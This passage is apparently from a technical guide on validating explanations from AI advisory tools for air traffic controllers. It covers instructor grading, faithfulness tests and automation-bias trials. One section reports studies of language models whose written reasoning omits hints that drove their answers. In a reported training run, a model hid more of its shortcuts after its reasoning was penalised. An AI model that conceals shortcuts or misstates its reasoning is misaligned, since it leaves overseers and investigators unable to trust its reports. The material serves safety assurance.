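An instructor watches each run, gives every competency one of four grades, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. In January 2025, Hawk failed all four competencies, and Falcon passed only coordination. The developers used the comments to revise Hawk, and in August it passed everything except safety.

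Neither agent had allowed any aircraft to lose separation in its first exam. Both failed on safety because the course requires a controller to *ensure* separation, meaning the aircraft should stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. One of the reports on Hawk lists six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

The corrected advisory for B keeps the aircraft apart, but it isn't robust to a late second instruction. B flies heading 030 for just under two minutes and then turns back onto 330. If the second instruction never comes, B continues north-east and passes 10.7 miles from A, which is safe. If it comes a minute late, they pass 4.7 miles apart. If it comes two minutes late, B turns back into A's path and they pass 0.7 miles apart. The plan would score perfectly in a simulation where every instruction is on time, but an instructor would want to know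 what stops a busy controller from giving the second turn late. The explanation on the screen gives a deadline only for the first turn, so it needs another line with a deadline for the second.

The grading is reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the same order, and the instructors were no less consistent about agents than about people. They still disagreed enough that a trial should use several instructors.

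Numerical measures can cover what instructors might overlook. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which sets out the safety argument for Bluebird's simulator, lists separation, fail-safe operation, correct handover to the next sector, time spent outside the sector's boundaries and fuel burn. An agent must always keep aircraft separated and should match experienced controllers on the other measures. The paper treats the accuracy of an agent's explanations as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. This is sensible because an agent could pass the exam and still give misleading reasons.

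### What an acceptance test should measure

Bluebird's exam grades an agent working alone. To test an explanation, a provider would have to grade a controller using the tool with and without the explanation. The provider could use the same forms but would need to add communication and human factors back in, because a controller absorbed in reading may miss a pilot's call. The instructors should grade recordings that don't reveal which version the controller saw.

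| Question | How to measure it | For aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Are the controller's decisions safer? | Instructors' grades and the separation achieved, including with late instructions | Does the controller give the second turn on time? |
| Does the controller understand the advice? | Questions with an answer that can be checked | "What would the tool propose if C were not there?" |
| What does the explanation cost the rest of the sector? | A second conflict elsewhere, and the time taken to notice it | Does the controller still see two aircraft converging 60 miles away? |
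| Does it help the controller tell good advice from bad? | A mixture of sound and faulty advisories | Does the controller reject a turn towards C? |
| Does the benefit last? | Repeated sessions over several weeks, then one without the tool | Can the controller still solve the conflict unaided? |

The second row matters because controllers in ARTIMATION and MAHALO rated their own understanding, and people can feel that they understand a tool but still wrongly predict what it will do. The last row matters because controllers' opinions of an agent change as they watch it repeat a mistake, and because skills fade without practice. British controllers already have to work at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector.

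The trial should still collect controllers' opinions, but use them to find faults. If every controller dislikes a display, it probably has a fault, and their comments may help identify it. High ratings are much weaker evidence, since people may like a display because it is familiar or because it always matches their own judgment. Some of the conflicts should involve four or five aircraft, and some should include an important aircraft that is easy to miss. Controllers also need enough practice that their results don't just favor the display most like their current screen.

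Explanations intended for training need a different trial. Participants in Toulouse thought the heat map and the storyboard might suit trainees, and Kent and colleagues have designed a detailed display of Agent Mallard's reasoning for familiarisation and validation. The display links each conflict to the tactic the agent chose and the resulting change of plan. The trial should test whether trainees who have studied the display can say, a week later, which kinds of traffic the agent handles badly.

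The simulator also has to be accurate, or a controller who rightly trusts "5.7 miles" will appear to have made a mistake. Carvell and colleagues checked theirs by replaying the instructions from real trainees' sessions. The simulated aircraft were on average 0.2 to 0.3 miles from their positions in the original sessions. That would be accurate enough for B's turn, which has a margin of 0.7 miles.

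Finally, the provider should decide in advance which result would count as success, and recruit enough people to detect it. If each controller tries both versions, the trial needs about 34 controllers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. That is as many as MAHALO recruited in two countries, and controllers are hard to release from duty. A provider that can find only a dozen should say beforehand that its trial can reveal serious problems with an explanation but can't rule out a modest benefit.

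## Check that the explanation is true and that bad advice is rejected

Suppose the tool proposes a detour that adds 2 miles to aircraft B's path instead of 4. When A reaches the crossing point, B is 6 miles short of it, so the two aircraft pass 6/√2, or about 4.2 miles, apart. The screen shows "B right 020, then 340. Passes behind A. C blocks left turn." All of this is true, but a controller who accepts the turn will lose separation.

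An explanation can also be false when the advice is good. The tool might propose the usual 4-mile detour and give C as the reason for turning right, although the network would have turned B right even with nothing to the west. B is safe, but the controller will wrongly expect a left turn the next time the west is clear, and an investigator who relies on the explanation will look for the wrong cause.

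An engineer can look for false explanations by experimenting on the software. Finding out whether people reject the 2-mile detour takes controllers.

### What EXP-17 leaves open

EXP-17 requires the applicant to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA lists validity as one of five attributes for assessing explanations, alongside understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness. Issue 02 suggests means of compliance for the other four but none for validity. EXP-17 doesn't specify whether a valid explanation has to be true of the traffic, the system or both, so an explanation such as "C blocks left turn" could pass under one reading and fail under another.

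EASA's newer drafts may include a test for validity, but neither its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 nor its consultation page for NPA 2025-07 mentions one. An applicant should check the text of both drafts and, in the meantime, agree on a test with the authority.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, the safety argument for Project Bluebird's simulator, proposes that agents display their plans in a form controllers already use, and that evidence for EXP-17 come from the instructors who assess the agents' planning. This works for plans because an instructor can compare what the agent displayed with what it did next. For example, if the display showed B turning back at 10:03 and the agent gave that instruction at 10:03, the display was accurate.

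Instructor review works less well for checking an agent's reasons. An instructor who sees "C blocks left turn" can confirm that C is there, but not that C affected the agent's decision. Instructors would probably accept a false reason if they would have given it themselves.

### Change the inputs and see what happens

After an incident, an investigator might test one explanation by removing the blocking aircraft it names and rerunning the recorded case. To test the method that produces the explanations, an engineer could collect 200 recorded advisories that name a blocking aircraft, rerun each case without that aircraft, and count how often the advice changes.

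The engineer needs to compare this count with the result of removing an aircraft that the text does not name. Suppose removing the named aircraft changes the advice in 40 of the 200 cases. If removing an unnamed aircraft changes it in 35, the named aircraft matter hardly more than the others. If removing an unnamed aircraft changes it in only two, the explanations contain some information but are still wrong or incomplete most of the time.

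A true reason can fail this test when a second reason supports the same advice. If C and a military area each prevent a left turn, removing C alone changes nothing, so the engineer has to remove both. How the engineer removes an aircraft also matters. Some networks have a fixed set of inputs for each aircraft, and filling C's with zeros might put a stationary aircraft in the corner of the sector. Nothing like that appears in the training data, so the network's response would reveal little about C. Moving C 40 miles west is usually a more reliable test.

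The same approach works for an attribution chart. The engineer changes the three inputs with the tallest bars by realistic amounts, then three others chosen at random, and compares how each set of changes affects the turn.

The saliency map that Mehmeti and colleagues drew for their routing program shows why such charts need testing. Its bars show only how much each input affects the highest score, but the program's choice depends on the differences between the scores for its three actions. Suppose the scores are 50 for left, 52 for straight on and 55 for right. Moving the no-fly zone a mile closer might lower all three by 10, which gives the zone a tall bar even though the program still turns right. Changing the heading by a degree might lower only the score for right, by 4, to 51. The program would then fly straight on, although the bar for heading is less than half as tall.

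A chart of the gap between the best score and the next best would answer "why right and not straight on?" much more directly. It wouldn't fix another problem with the routing program. One of the program's six inputs, the distance to the target, follows from the aircraft's position, so the bar for distance shows what would happen if the target became further away while neither it nor the aircraft moved, which is impossible.

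### Randomise the weights and compare methods

Another test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers. A chart that describes what a network has learned should then change beyond recognition. Plain gradients, the type of calculation behind the routing program's bars, passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharper pictures, gave much the same picture as before. It had largely traced the edges in the image, which look convincing to a person whether or not the network uses them.

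The controller's text for B, "C blocks left turn", would fail this test. Separate software calculates from geometry that a left turn would bring B too close to C, so the same words would still appear if every weight in the network were random. The text correctly describes the traffic but provides no evidence about the network.

That may be acceptable for the controller, who mainly needs to know about the traffic, but the wording should match what the software has established. "C blocks left turn" is fine, but "Left turn rejected because of C" describes the tool's reasoning, so the manufacturer should have to support it with the deletion test before displaying it. A specification could apply EXP-17 to each sentence separately.

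Engineers can also run several attribution methods on the same output. In the earlier delay example, the Shapley values were 6 minutes for the weather and 8 for the runway queue. Removing each input from the full prediction instead gives 8 and 10. The queue has the larger value under both methods, and the sizes differ because the methods measure slightly different things. If the order differed too, the engineer would have to find out which method better predicts the effect of a real change before showing either result to anyone.

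Several methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a flaw, such as an unrepresentative sample of past flights. A better check is to build a case with a known answer. The engineer trains a version of the tool that receives no data on traffic west of B. Any explanation that gives C as that version's reason must be false, and a method that produces one shouldn't be trusted on the real tool.

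### When the tool explains itself in words

A language model could write the explanation for B in fluent English, preceded by several paragraphs of reasoning, but that reasoning may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in about 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

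Both models are old, but the method is easy to reuse. An engineer could add a note to the input that the previous controller turned B right. If the advice then changes from left to right but the written reasoning mentions only C, the reasoning is incomplete at best.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable account of what it did. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google reported in October 2026 that during a training run it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

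A manufacturer of air traffic tools could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose controllers rate the assistant's reasoning and give low marks to "most flights in the training data turned right here". If the manufacturer trains the model on those ratings, the model will probably stop writing that sentence but keep its preference for right turns. It would be better to avoid training on ratings of the reasoning, record the reasoning for engineers and investigators, and produce the controller's short text separately. The short text would need its own tests, including a comparison with the reasoning it came from.

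### Build a system that controllers can follow

Many of these tests become unnecessary if the system's own calculation is the explanation. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes a planner for en-route traffic that works this way. The planner builds on displays of the "solution space", the set of moves that are both safe and allowed. In 2024, Maastricht's upper-airspace control centre introduced such a display for resolving conflicts.

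The planner lays a grid over the sector, with points 2.5 miles apart. From B's position, it finds every point that B could fly to in a straight line without coming within 5 miles of another aircraft. It discards points that would need a turn of more than 60 degrees, lie less than 10 miles away or delay B by more than five minutes. Each remaining point n gets a cost:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the flying time to the point and h(n) is the time to fly straight from there to B's exit from the sector. The planner picks the point with the lowest total time, then repeats the process from there until the point it picks is the exit. It allows up to five turning points.

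Suppose B's exit is 40 miles beyond the crossing point, and B would reach it in 10.5 minutes by flying straight. The 2-mile detour would take 10.75 minutes and the 4-mile detour 11 minutes. The planner excludes the 2-mile detour because it would bring B within 4.2 miles of A. An engineer or a controller can display the points the planner searched, the areas it excluded and the aircraft responsible for each excluded area.

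Zou and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of a Dutch sector that 20 aircraft entered at once, all at the same level. They ran 50 random scenarios, each with and without a no-fly zone, for a total of 2,000 flights. The planner found a conflict-free path for 99.60% of flights, with a mean delay of 12.6 seconds, when it detected conflicts by measuring the distance to each aircraft. When it instead drew zones where conflicts would occur, it found one for 98.95%, with a mean delay of 15.2 seconds.

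Only the second method can show which aircraft makes an area unsafe, so the difference of 2.6 seconds per flight and 13 more failures (21 instead of 8) is a rough measure of the trade-off for the better explanation. That seems small, although a flight that failed continued on its direct route whether or not there was a conflict. The version with zones was also faster, at about 3 milliseconds per aircraft instead of 7, so a controller could try out alternatives without noticeable delay.

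The system fails more often when its advice must be simpler. When the researchers allowed only one turning point, which would be easier to read and give over the radio, the version with zones found a path for 91.25% of flights and failed on the other 175.

The planner can also weigh delay against distance from other traffic, using a version that measures distances directly. The cost of a path is then

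w × (delay / 300 seconds) + (1 − w) × (5 miles / closest distance)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Compare the usual 4-mile detour for B (30 seconds, 5.7 miles) with a 6-mile detour (45 seconds, 7.1 miles), counting only A as traffic. At w = 0.5, the costs are 0.49 and 0.43, so the planner prefers the longer detour. At w = 0.8, they are 0.257 and 0.261, and it narrowly prefers the shorter one. Anybody who asks why B flew the extra 2 miles can get these sums as the answer, and there is no need to test whether they are the real reason.

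Controllers could understand every step and still receive bad advice. The planner assumes constant speeds, level flight and instantaneous turns, and it ignores uncertainty about where the aircraft will be. The turn that brought A and B within 4.5 miles of each other also came from a clear calculation with an unrealistic assumption. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the 5 miles, which would help but cause some delay.

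Some questions about the planner also have unsatisfying answers. It plans one flight at a time and treats the flights it has already planned as fixed, so it may turn flight B rather than flight A only because it planned A first. The faster version keeps only one route to each point, so it can miss a path that exists. Its display should therefore show "no path found" and never "no path available".

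The contrast with the routing program is instructive, but it isn't a fair race:

| | Solution-space planner | Reinforcement-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| How it chooses | Searches conflict-free points for the path with the least delay | A trained network scores left, right and straight on |
| What it can display | The search itself and the areas it excluded | A bar chart calculated from the network's slopes |
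| Reported test | 2,000 simulated flights, 20 at a time | A sample flight by one aircraft past one fixed no-fly zone |
| Reported result | A path for 98.95% or 99.60% of flights, depending on the method | It reached the target and stayed out of the zone |
| Tested with controllers | No | No |

Mehmeti and colleagues report no success rate, and Zou and colleagues did not run a learned agent on their traffic, so neither study gives a figure for the performance gap between readable and learned systems. The common claim that readable systems perform worse may still be true. Zou and colleagues also note that they use "interpretability" to describe the structure of the algorithm, and that they have not tested whether controllers understand it.

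Mehmeti and colleagues plan to try a middle way called reward decomposition. The developer trains the network to predict a separate score for each goal, and the system adds the scores to choose an action. For B, a right turn might score −2 for separation and −4 for delay, a total of −6. A left turn might score −30 and −1, a total of −31. The display can then truthfully show that the left turn was rejected because of its separation score. The engineer still needs the deletion test to find out whether C made that score so low.

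### Whether people reject wrong advice

Medicine offers better evidence on this question than air traffic control, and it isn't encouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors were given six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group with correct advice.

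Unlike that trial, an older and larger one compared advice with and without an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw pictures marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

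| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model caused a drop of about 11 points. The explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, and the difference was not significant. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But a hospital could not have relied on the pictures to protect patients from the biased model.

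Controllers may do better than these clinicians because they can check a turn against geometry and the radar screen. Air traffic research hasn't properly tested this yet. Neither ARTIMATION nor MAHALO measured how often controllers accepted unsafe advice with and without an explanation. Controllers did catch mistakes in the sessions run by Procter and colleagues, but their task was to comment on the agents, and they had no sector to run.

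EASA is moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors, according to Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. That is at least a more suitable place for it, since an applicant would more naturally measure over-reliance in a simulator. However, Issue 02 notes that the EU regulation on air traffic services contains no human-factors requirements for equipment design, whereas large aeroplanes have had them for years. Issue 02 refers applicants to research guidance instead.

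### A test with the 2-mile detour

In a well-designed tool, the 2-mile detour should never reach the controller, because a separate program would calculate that the aircraft would pass 4.2 miles apart and block it. The danger is that the separate program may have the same fault. Suppose old wind data leads both programs to put B's speed at 456 knots when it is flying at 480. They would calculate that B would be 8 miles short of the crossing point when A got there, and that the two would pass 5.8 miles apart. The separate program would then approve the turn, even though the aircraft would still pass 4.2 miles apart.

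A provider could show this advisory to controllers with different explanations:

| Text on the screen | What the controller could notice |
|---|---|
| Passes behind A. C blocks left turn. | Nothing, without working out the geometry |
| 5.8 miles behind A. C blocks left turn. | Nothing, without working out the geometry |
| 5.8 miles behind A with B at 456 knots. C blocks left turn. | The radar label gives B's speed as 480 |

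The second text looks more informative than the first but may well be more dangerous, because a figure above 5 miles is reassuring. It describes the tool's calculation accurately but gives no sign of the error. The third text lets the controller check an assumption against information from a different source. An explanation meant to help people catch errors needs at least one assumption they can check this way.

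Better still, the software could compare the two speeds and withhold the turn. But developers can only automate the checks they have thought of, and a controller may notice a discrepancy that nobody anticipated.

The trial has to score good and bad advice separately. Imagine that each controller sees 30 sound advisories and 10 faulty ones:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
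| Sound advisories accepted | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Faulty advisories accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 33 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

Controllers now agree with the tool more often, but they make the same number of correct decisions. They also accept 50% more unsafe turns, and accepting an unsafe turn does far more harm than rejecting a sound one. A report that gave only the average would not show this.

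Ten faults in 40 advisories will also make controllers more wary than they are on a normal shift. A more realistic trial would give each controller a long run of good advice and then a single faulty turn. That takes many more people, because each controller responds to only one fault. To have an 80% chance of telling an acceptance rate of 50% from one of 20%, the provider would need about 39 controllers with the explanation and another 39 without it. Few providers can spare that many, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

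This test matters most for tools that argue with the controller. For systems that share work with a person (Level 2B), EASA wants the tool to identify when a strategy is suboptimal and propose a better one "through argumentation". It also wants the tool to be able to act on a refusal. Such arguments could help when a tired controller has fixed on a poor plan. But if the controller has just rightly refused the 2-mile detour, a persuasive argument could change their mind, so the trial should include cases where the person is right and the tool is wrong.

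### Should the effort go into testing instead?

The medical results might lead a manufacturer to spend its money on testing the advice, and it would have strong reasons to do so. The provider wants to know whether B's turn keeps the aircraft apart, and a simulator can measure that directly, thousands of times. An explanation protects B only if it is true, the controller reads it and it changes a bad decision, and any of these can fail. Controllers already work safely with conflict warnings that are often false and come with no reasons, because they have learned when to doubt them. Instructors also found unsafe habits in both agents just by watching them work in the exam that Carvell and colleagues adapted from the trainees' course.

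This argument seems right for routine traffic. No explanation can make up for a tool that often proposes bad turns, and controllers don't have time to check the quality of its advice.

Testing is weaker for rare faults. Suppose one advisory in 10,000 is unsafe. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent cases with no failures. A centre that issues 200 advisories a day would issue an unsafe one about every 50 days. The 30,000 cases help only if they include whatever triggers the fault. If none of the simulated cases uses old wind data, the tool could pass them all and still send B on the 2-mile detour.

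Engineers can use explanations to find conditions worth testing, such as the tool's dependence on wind data. Controllers can sometimes use them to catch a wrong assumption during live operations. After an incident, investigators need to know why the tool gave its advice, and a pass rate doesn't show this. The objection to "black boxes" that the pilots' association raised with Halldale also applies to explanations that fail the faithfulness tests, because a chart that would look the same if the model's weights were random doesn't show how the tool reached its advice.

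EASA's approach includes both learning assurance and explainability, so applicants do not have to choose between them. The special condition that the UK CAA put out for consultation describes four building blocks: an analysis of trustworthiness, learning assurance, explainability, and mitigation of the remaining risk in the "AI black box". Applicants still have to decide how much safety to credit to each. This matters most when a manufacturer argues that a bad advisory cannot be catastrophic because a controller will check it. The credit for that check should be based on a trial in which controllers are given faulty advice. If they accept four faulty turns out of ten, their checking makes accepted bad turns 2.5 times rarer, and the centre would see one about every 125 days instead of every 50.
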